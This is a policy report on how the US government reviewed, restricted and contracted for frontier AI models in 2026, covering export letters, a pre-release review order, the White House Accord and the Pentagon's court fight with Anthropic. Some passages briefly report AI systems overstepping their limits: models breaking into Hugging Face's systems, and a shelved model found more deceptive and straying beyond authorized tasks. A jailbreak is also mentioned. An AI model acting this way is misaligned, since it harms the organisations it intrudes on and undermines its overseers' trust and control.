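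The government proposed the control to the other Wassenaar countries within the first year, but BIS had to extend it in January 2021 and again a year later, for a total of three years (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). Software in this category becomes EAR99 when the control expires, unless BIS extends the control again or gives the software a permanent entry. If BIS did neither, exporters have been able to send these programs to most places without a license since January 2023.

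### How far the comparison with hosted models holds

Unlike the publisher of PGP, a company can withdraw a hosted model. Convicting Zimmermann would not have let customs investigators recall PGP, whereas Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours. Controls on access are therefore much easier to enforce than controls on published code, but the case for requiring approval before a launch is also weaker, because the company can correct many mistakes afterward. Publishing a model's weights is closely comparable to publishing PGP, so officials can only act before publication.

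A company that hosts a model can also see how customers use it, which a company selling hacking tools often can't. The purpose test in the 2021 rule might therefore work better for models than for the tools it was written for. Anthropic, for example, could close the account of a user attacking a hospital but not that of a user testing his own network, although it would have to monitor their conversations to tell the difference.

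Under the encryption rules of 2000, companies selling non-retail software by download had to block foreign government addresses and make each customer confirm that the software was not for a government, but they did not have to check passports. The bureau also let American companies share encryption technology with their foreign employees in the United States, except for nationals of the seven embargoed countries. If Lutnick had accepted similar precautions in June 2026, Anthropic might not have had to shut its models down for everyone.

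The speech cases would help an AI company less than their reputation suggests. Both courts protected source code because programmers read it, and nobody reads model weights that way. The Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether object code is protected. A model's replies have a stronger claim to protection than its weights because people read them. If a court accepted that argument, the June order would look vulnerable, because it had much the same faults that the Ninth Circuit found in the encryption rules: no time limit, no clear standard for lifting it and almost no route to a judge.

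The comparison is weakest on what reviewers would have to measure. The Texas firm knew its program's key length and could write it on a form. Anthropic could not do the same for Fable 5's ability to help attackers, which people can only estimate by testing. Thousands of hours of testing before launch did not prevent Amazon's jailbreak. Encryption reviewers also asked how a product stopped users from altering it, and companies could usually give a definite answer, whereas an honest AI developer has to say that its safeguards will sometimes fail.

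Updates would also be harder to handle. An official at the Texas firm could truthfully certify that only the key length had changed, but a developer that retrains a model can't know that it has changed only one ability. Even with a perfect list of abilities, regulators would still have to decide which ones to control. The request behind Amazon's jailbreak, to find and fix flaws in code, is the kind of work that security researchers were defending in 2015.

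## Government review before release since June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. He told several agencies to set up a voluntary review in which AI companies could show the government their most capable models before releasing them. The agencies finished the detailed rules, known as the framework, around the start of August. The White House chose not to publish them, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended meetings about them.

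Trump had declined to sign a very similar order less than two weeks earlier because he worried it would stifle innovation. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the only substantive difference is that the final order gives the government 30 days with each model, while the May draft would have given it 90. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports a smaller change. The commerce secretary must now work on the testing through the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that includes CAISI.

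### The steps of the review

Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, to design the review. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives only an outline of the review.

1. The lab asks the government whether the model is a "covered frontier model". It can ask while it is still developing the model.
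2. Officials measure the model's cyber abilities with a classified set of tests.
3. The director of the NSA decides whether the model is over the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA.
4. If it is, the lab gives the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect the lab's trade secrets and keep the model secure.
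5. The lab and the government choose trusted partners to use the model next. A bank or a power company could then repair its own systems before attackers get a similar tool.
6. The lab releases the model to the public, and no official has to approve this.

The lab can skip any of the first five steps, or all of them.

The government's 30 days with a model come before the trusted partners get it. Many reports, including *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), place the 30 days before the public launch instead. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have a model before the public does, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. If a lab gave the government the full 30 days and then gave partners such as banks two months, the public would wait about as long as the 90 days in the draft that Trump would not sign.

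The classified tests determine only which models are covered. The order sets no standard for whether a covered model is safe enough to launch, so officials who have concerns after 30 days with a model can tell the lab but cannot fail the model.

The law firm Ropes & Gray considers it significant that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, has the deciding role. The NSA presumably knows more than NIST about how real attackers work. But because the threshold is secret, a company may not know in advance whether its model will be covered. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes the tests as something companies could use to assess their own models, but the order only provides for sharing assessments with developers "as appropriate".

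The NSA, which spies on foreign networks, may also want a month with a new model for purposes unrelated to whether the public should get it. Three days after signing the order, Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry on making the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ropes & Gray adds that foreign developers may be reluctant to give their models to an American signals intelligence agency.

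The order gives the NSA no means of obtaining an unreleased model that a lab declines to share, and a lab may still release a model that the NSA has designated as covered. Breaking Defense (2026) wrote that companies could not opt out of the NSA's oversight, which is true only in the sense that the NSA must maintain its tests whether or not anybody volunteers, and could presumably run them on any public model as a customer.

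### The clause on licensing

Under a clause Trump included in the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't cite that section as a source of licensing power, but they keep whatever powers they have under other laws, as a later section confirms. This is why Commerce could send its letter to Anthropic without breaking the order. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who runs the think tank's technology policy work, calls the administration's actions a "stark contradiction" of the clause, which is fair as a comment on the clause's spirit.

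A company could not have enforced the clause in court anyway, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. Just Security argues that Trump needed a statute to require licenses lawfully, and that he cited none. If that is right, he gave up very little by disclaiming the power to require them.

### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI was testing unreleased models before Trump signed the order. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI on May 5, 2026. Under these agreements, developers may give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, which lets testers see what the underlying model can do.

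These agreements cover more kinds of risk than the order. CAISI looks at biological and chemical weapons as well as cyberattacks, whereas the order's threshold depends only on cyber abilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful for culturing a pathogen could fall outside the order and still concern CAISI.

The agreements are also voluntary, and Amazon and Meta were not among the five companies that had signed by May. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not require anyone to tell the public about the tests. Davis Wright Tremaine expects CAISI to play a meaningful part in the new reviews because it has so much of the government's technical expertise. But the order gives NIST, which houses CAISI, only a consulting role, so the government's experts on testing models may have little say in what happens after the tests.

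### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials went through it with staff from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The companies had earlier seen a draft and sent back changes. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that attendees could read the final version at the meeting but not scan or photograph it. They agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

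Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest description, based on accounts from several people briefed on the meetings. They said a covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that the framework doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review, and no single office would run it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

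This definition does not obviously match the order's. Trump asked for a threshold of cyber ability that the NSA could measure, but the people briefed on the framework described something closer to a general impression. One of them told Axios that the government was in effect saying to companies, "you know what I mean". Perhaps companies are supposed to use the description to decide which models to bring in, and the classified tests then determine which ones are covered. The vagueness is a small problem for OpenAI, which can guess that its next flagship will count. A smaller lab with one very good coding model would have more trouble, and such a lab may not have been at the meeting.

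The order classifies the threshold, which gave officials a legal reason to keep it secret, but they had no such reason to withhold the framework. A White House official told Axios that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling". His criticism has some merit, because parts of what the sources described, such as the access logs, would be of little use to an attacker. The White House had still not released the framework by October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

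The framework also applied too late in a model's development to address the incident that most worried people that summer. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed three similar cases involving its own models. Axios' sources said the framework had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that models cause before release. If companies submit models only shortly before launch, a model can misbehave during development months before any reviewer sees it.

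### The exclusion of open-weight models

Three people familiar with the policy told Politico that it would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Axios' sources agreed, and added that, by its own terms, nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models once their developers have released them. Officials said at a meeting that they were considering whether to include open models later (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*).

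The exclusion makes sense for Chinese models. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the open model Kimi K3, is very unlikely to submit it voluntarily to the NSA. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at a lobbying firm, told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for such models. Open models were also less capable than the best closed American ones, so the government had less to learn from them.

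Excluding open models is harder to justify for American companies, because officials could simply ask them for early access. A company can't recall weights after publishing them, so the exclusion leaves out the launches where review before release would be most useful, at least once open models become capable enough to matter.

### The September coalition letter

Twenty-eight organizations wrote to Trump on September 9 asking him to publish the framework (ARI 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. Public Citizen and the Consumer Federation of America signed it, as did Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, two groups that normally want less regulation.

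The signatories accepted that the government might have to withhold some passages for security or confidentiality, but wanted it to disclose the standards, the structure of the process and the operational details. They argued that a framework shown only to the largest companies puts smaller labs and open-source developers at a disadvantage and could help entrench the big companies' models. They also pointed out that members of Congress were drafting AI legislation without being able to read the administration's rules.

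The groups wrote in their letter that the power to deny or restrict public access "rests" in the framework, but the order gives nobody that power. They could not check what the framework itself contained, and they were complaining about this.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has the clearest public record of any launch the government delayed in advance. On June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI made the models available to a small group of trusted partners. In its announcement, which the Center for American Progress quotes, the company said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and was starting with a limited preview "at their request". It had also told the government who the partners were.

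OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, began a post about the launch with "bad news" and said that the company had planned to release the models to everybody that day. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, which followed on July 9. The government's request therefore delayed the broad launch by 13 days.

It is less clear who chose the partners. OpenAI said only that it had shared their names with the government, which could mean that it asked for approval or just informed the government of its choices. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says that the government vetted the partners and that OpenAI acted under pressure.

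The 13 days fell in the period when only trusted partners had the models, and the order doesn't limit how long that period can last. They also ended about three weeks before officials finished the framework, so the best-documented review can't show whether the rules have changed how officials behave.

### The record of later launches

In July, Google said it had given the government access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber before releasing it. Google's statement is the only evidence of this, and Google did not say whether officials asked for any changes.

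Much less has been documented since then. According to Axios, by September 9 OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach the company's own highest level of cybersecurity risk. A test of cyber ability would very likely cover that model, so if OpenAI took part, reviewing it was probably the first serious use of the framework.

More closed models followed from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn. Google had released four models in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and Anthropic announced two models the same month in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Amazon released an open-weight model on December 1, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open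 weights* (2026).

In the table, "not established" means that the question is open. It does not mean that there was no review.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Did the government see it first? | Did it ask for limits? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 9 | Yes | Yes, after the launch, then by letter | None before launch; Fable 5 offline from June 12 to July 1 |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26 to partners, July 9 to the public | Yes | Yes | 13 days |
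| Google 3.5 Flash Cyber | July | Yes, according to Google | Not established | Not established |
| GPT-6 Astra | By September 9 | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then shelved | Not established | Not established; OpenAI cited its own tests | Not released |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon | October 28 (Carbon, selected users), November 18 (Neon) | Not established | Not established | Not established |
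| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Amazon Ergo (open weights) | December 1 | Not established; outside the framework as of August | Not established | Not established |

Officials probably saw most of the closed models in advance. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have agreements with CAISI, and Anthropic promised early access to important new models when Commerce lifted its order in June. Whether officials asked for changes is much harder to guess, because neither side has to mention a request made weeks before the public has heard of a model. OpenAI disclosed the June request when it had to explain why most customers couldn't use a model it had just announced.

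Google released four models in seven weeks, which suggests that any reviews in the autumn were fairly quick. Four consecutive 30-day reviews would take about four months, so Google must have overlapped the reviews, kept them short or skipped some.

A limited launch does not prove that the government intervened. Gemini 4 Carbon was available only to selected users when Artificial Analysis tested it in late October, much like GPT-5.6 in June. But companies often try out a product on a few customers first, and they sometimes restrict models for their own reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April before any official had told it to.

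OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra looks like another case of this kind. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. The government's threshold concerns how well a model can hack, so a reviewer following the order could have found nothing new in GPT-6.1 Astra and missed the reason OpenAI dropped it. The decision was also a bigger setback for OpenAI than the government's request in June, which delayed GPT-5.6 by two weeks, because GPT-6.1 Astra never came out.

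Amazon had much less reason to show Ergo to the government before release, because the framework, as described in August, did not cover open-weight models. Officials may have changed that since, or Amazon may have offered early access anyway.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of xAI) signed a set of safety commitments, usually called the White House Accord. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists four layers: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by the company's board. "Morally binding" here means that nobody can enforce the commitments.

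The auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The companies also said they would try to make sure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which had happened at Hugging Face. Trump called the agreement "almost like a constitution" and said he might set up a ten-person board to police AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as telling the companies to police themselves.

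The companies had set no dates. An administration task force on AI, which adopted its charter in mid-October according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, met them on December 3 and agreed on some. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the full list:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
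|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably audit against, which is a little odd. Stan points out that they also have no deadline for finishing. The standards are internal, so a company could meet the January deadline with undemanding rules. The promise about the board is weaker still. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" hold the meeting.

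None of these commitments is tied to a launch, so Google could sign up an auditor on December 31 and release a new model the same day, before the auditor had looked at anything. But the Accord does cover monitoring of what models do inside a company, which the review under the order largely misses. Such monitoring would help with incidents like the one at Hugging Face, which happened before any launch, and would also cover the sort of fault that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra.

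### Whether this amounts to licensing

As written, the order and the framework have at most one of the six elements of a regulated release, but officials' actions have come closer to regulation.

| Element | Order and framework | Accord | Practice since June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Partly; the threshold exists but is secret | No; the commitments apply at all times | Officials chose models case by case |
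| Duty to notify | No | No | Anthropic promised early access; the head of BIS warned others to cooperate |
| Review standard | No; the tests only decide which models are covered | Only for audits, and the companies set it | None that officials have published |
| Power to refuse | No | No | Officials delayed GPT-5.6 by request and stopped two Anthropic models by letter |
| Penalty | No | No | Only for violating a license requirement |
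| Appeal | No | No | No court has ruled |

This process is nearly the reverse of the encryption review in 2000. Exporters knew what to submit and how long to wait, and they could appeal, while officials had little power to stop a sale. Today a lab with a frontier model has no published form to fill in and nobody to appeal to, yet officials have shown that they can stop the model within hours.

Several writers therefore say that the government is already licensing frontier models in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day OpenAI announced its limited preview, said that the order had actually created an involuntary approval system, and that events had proved this correct. Conner made the same case for the Center for American Progress in August. He conceded that no single step had created a licensing system, but thought that together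 the steps amounted to one. The two think tanks' agreement carries some weight because they usually disagree about regulation. Axios' *AI+ Government* used the looser phrase "shadow AI policy" for interventions in particular companies without clear rules.

The best evidence for their view is how officials treated the two companies they asked to restrict their models. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 and was able to launch it after 13 days. Anthropic did not take down its models when asked, and it received a letter from Commerce the same afternoon. A company planning its next launch could reasonably conclude that a White House request is effectively an order. Kessler, the head of BIS, said as much to Congress in July.

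Conner overstates the case when he says that the administration is now individually approving the latest models. He had good evidence of this for one launch, GPT-5.6, but an Axios story about a "green light" does not support his claim that the practice is formal. Both documented interventions also came within a single month, before the framework existed. Conner is right if officials have quietly made requests before every launch, but if they have made none since June 2026, the interventions that month may have been a panicked reaction to two unusually capable sets of models. The public record does not show which happened. Publishing the framework would only partly settle the question, because the requests that mattered in June were made by phone and letter.

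"Licensing" also overstates what a company gets, because a firm can show a license to a court, a customer or the next administration. OpenAI could not have enforced the approval it got for GPT-5.6, and officials could have reversed their decision on July 10.

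## Procurement and contracts

The US government also buys from AI companies, which gives it another way to put pressure on them. It can refuse to buy a model, insist on its own terms or stop its contractors from using the model. The Pentagon tried all three on Anthropic in early 2026, three months before the export order. It objected then that Anthropic restricted its models too much, whereas in June officials thought the safeguards on Fable 5 were too weak. These complaints are compatible because the first was about what soldiers could do with Claude and the second was about what the public could do.

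### The disagreement over military uses

Anthropic had been a well-regarded supplier. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. National security users could use their own version, Claude Gov, for work such as offensive cyber operations.

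Anthropic's terms still prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude or block any of it.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on the military's use of Claude with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI's ability to analyze Americans' data in mind. The Pentagon held that the military, not a supplier, decides how to act within the law.

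On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Hegseth said he would otherwise designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defense. These threats are hard to reconcile, since they treat the same company as both a likely saboteur and an indispensable supplier. Amodei refused on February 26.

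### What agencies and contractors could no longer do

The government responded with four measures in less than a week.

| Measure | What it prohibited | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump's post, February 27 | Any federal agency using Anthropic's technology, with six months for some to phase it out | Struck down in California |
| Hegseth's post, February 27 | Any military contractor, supplier or partner doing any business with Anthropic | Struck down in California; the government conceded it had no statutory basis |
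| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, March 3 | Anthropic supplying the Pentagon's national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Struck down in California |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, March 3 | The Pentagon and its contractors using Claude in the department's systems | Upheld in Washington |

Hegseth's post went furthest. A company that sold boots to the Army could not have used Claude to answer its customers' emails.

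Agencies acted on Trump's post within days. The Treasury stopped using Claude, Homeland Security planned to block it with firewalls, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude.

More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with the military. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they stayed in place.

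Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the two designations rested on different statutes. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the first three measures on March 26, but the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the fourth. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the appeals judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war. JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* explained that contractors could then do business with Anthropic again but could not use Claude for Pentagon work on covered systems.

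News reports in April said that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model.

### The ruling in California

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Under § 3252, a supply-chain risk is the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin held that Congress meant covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product, and not open insistence on contract terms.

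The Pentagon had also skipped steps. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but his letters did not discuss any. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

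Michael warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. The government stopped defending this claim after Anthropic showed that it can't reach a model once the military has installed it. The government argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it. At a hearing in July, government lawyers said models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

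This worry is reasonable, since nobody can test a large model for every hidden behavior. But it applies equally to OpenAI's models, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI. The remaining difference was that officials no longer trusted Anthropic, and they gave its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason. Lin concluded that they had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, and that they should have given it notice and a chance to reply first.

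She did not order the Pentagon to keep buying Claude. It could always have chosen another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the changeover.

Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case, has a point about dependence. Such dependence is a good reason to drop a supplier, but not to forbid other contractors, such as a company that makes boots for the Army, from using that supplier's chatbot.

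### The ruling in Washington

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's detailed account of the opinion, explains that § 4713 comes from a 2018 law with a broader definition. That definition covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, held that the person needs no bad motive, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

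They accepted that Anthropic has no remote switch for Claude. But the company shapes how each new version behaves, and the Pentagon can't use old versions forever. They also thought Hegseth could end the use of Claude entirely instead of examining each contractor's use of it. They found that any error in failing to give advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic had since sent its objections and Hegseth had rejected them.

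Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the verbs near it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress meant deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

Henderson's reading is more persuasive. Every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's view nearly any developer could qualify as a supply-chain risk if it disagreed with the Pentagon about a refusal. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats that concerned it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling treats open licensing terms much like hostile acts. CCIA,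 a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court and is hardly neutral, but its members are the companies that would be subject to the rule.

### How both rulings can stand

The two courts ruled on different orders under different statutes. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive power to review designations under § 4713, so Lin could not rule on the § 4713 designation. The D.C. Circuit said that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition in § 3252, but that her decision did not control a case under the broader § 4713.

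The rulings are harder to reconcile on why the government acted. Lin found that officials were retaliating for Anthropic's public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that they had excluded the company because it refused a contract term. Hegseth tied his threat to the contract term two days before Amodei published his refusal, which supports the D.C. Circuit's finding. But the refusal does not explain why the housing finance regulator also had to stop using Claude, or why Hegseth called Anthropic arrogant in his post. Perhaps the contract dispute led to the narrow exclusion that the D.C. Circuit reviewed, and anger led to the wider bans that only Lin reviewed.

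Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had given Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. If the court grants it, it will normally set aside the panel's ruling while it considers the case, as the Ninth Circuit did in Bernstein's case.

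For now, the Pentagon and its contractors still can't use Claude on covered work, but civilian agencies can buy it. The government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling.

### Comparing the government's levers

| | Is-informed letter | § 3252 designation | § 4713 designation | Contract term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | The developer that receives it | Suppliers of the Pentagon's national security systems | Suppliers of the agency's information systems | The agency and the company that sign |
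| Finding needed | In June, an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system, and milder measures would not do | Someone may manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive | None |
| Speed | Immediate | Immediate, once the Pentagon has made written findings and notified Congress | After notice and a chance to reply, or immediately if urgent | When both sides sign |
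| What a court can review | Probably only constitutional claims and clear breaches of a legal limit | Reasons, procedure and constitutional claims, in a district court | Much the same questions, but only in the D.C. Circuit and with more deference | Breach of contract, and retaliation for speech |

A designation does little to stop a launch. Anthropic launched Fable 5 while one was in force, and only the export letter took the model offline. The pressure from a designation is financial and falls mostly on companies that sell to the government or hope to.

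On the other hand, a designation leaves a record that a judge can examine. Judge Lin wrote 59 pages about a four-page memo. The June letter did more damage to ordinary users, but no judge ever examined the reasons for it.

The government can also combine these forms of pressure. A company that has already lost Pentagon business has more reason to give way when Commerce threatens its business with foreign customers, and Anthropic was still contesting the designation when it chose to negotiate over the letter.

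### Federal contract terms in 2026

Hegseth issued the most important contract rule in a January 9 memo, ordering that "any lawful use" language go into every Pentagon contract for AI services. OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the measures against Anthropic.

A promise to allow "any lawful use" clearly overrides a usage policy, but it is less clear whether a model's refusal of a lawful request breaks that promise. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which declined some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nobody suggested bad faith. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the agency might have called those refusals a breach. A supplier would therefore want to specify in the contract whether the clause covers the model's refusals as well as the customer's permitted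 uses.

The government also proposed new terms for civilian and military purchases. HSF Kramer says they would give the government free rein over the AI tools it buys, among other conditions. The terms were still proposals in late June, when the firm thought they could take effect by early fall.

The Pentagon already tested new versions of Claude and had notice of changes, regardless of what its contracts required. Anthropic can't update an installed model the way a company patches ordinary software. It has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test on realistic tasks before approving it. The Pentagon therefore learns of every change in advance and can keep using the old version in the meantime.

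Most private customers have no such protection, because they use a model on the provider's servers. Fable 5, for example, came back in July under the same name but with stricter safeguards.

### What the June shutdown did to customers

Fable 5 had been public for three days when it went offline, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. Any business using it on June 12 had been using something else on June 8. It is therefore hard to take at face value the "existential" harm claimed by Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued. Legion's better argument, reported by The Next Web, was that AI advances too quickly for a company to recover ground lost during a suspension. Losing a model would do much more damage if customers had relied on it for a year.

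A product built on a model can fail in more than one way when the model is shut down. Suppose a program drafts contracts by sending a lawyer's instructions to Fable 5. If the program's developers have not planned for a shutdown, the lawyer gets an error message. If they have, the program switches to an older model, which may overlook a clause that Fable 5 would have caught. The second failure is harder to notice, so the developers need to test the older model on real work beforehand.

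A future order could cut off only the foreign members of a team. In June everyone lost access, including Legion's American employees and its Canadian developers. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. With that data, Anthropic could keep a model available to Americans while blocking their colleagues in Toronto.

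Safety testers also lost access. The order cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while it was evaluating the models, although Britain is a close ally and the evaluation might have helped settle how serious the jailbreak was.

Many companies buy models through a cloud platform such as Amazon's or Microsoft's instead of from the developer. Some use two platforms in case one fails, but an order against the developer removes the model from every platform at once. When Fable 5 returned, cloud customers also had to wait longer for it than Anthropic's direct customers. Cloud customers have their contract with the platform, so they may have no direct claim against the developer.

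Service guarantees offer limited protection against a long shutdown. A guarantee of 99.9 percent availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, and Fable 5 was offline for more than 18 days. But such guarantees usually pay out in credits and exclude events outside the provider's control, which would probably include a government order. It is not documented whether Anthropic or the cloud companies paid refunds or credits in June.

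### Law-firm advice

HSF Kramer advises businesses to review their vendor contracts, their controls on who can use a model, and their plans for suddenly losing access to one. The advice is sensible, but the firm earns money from such work, and the advice does not show that any provider has agreed to better terms.

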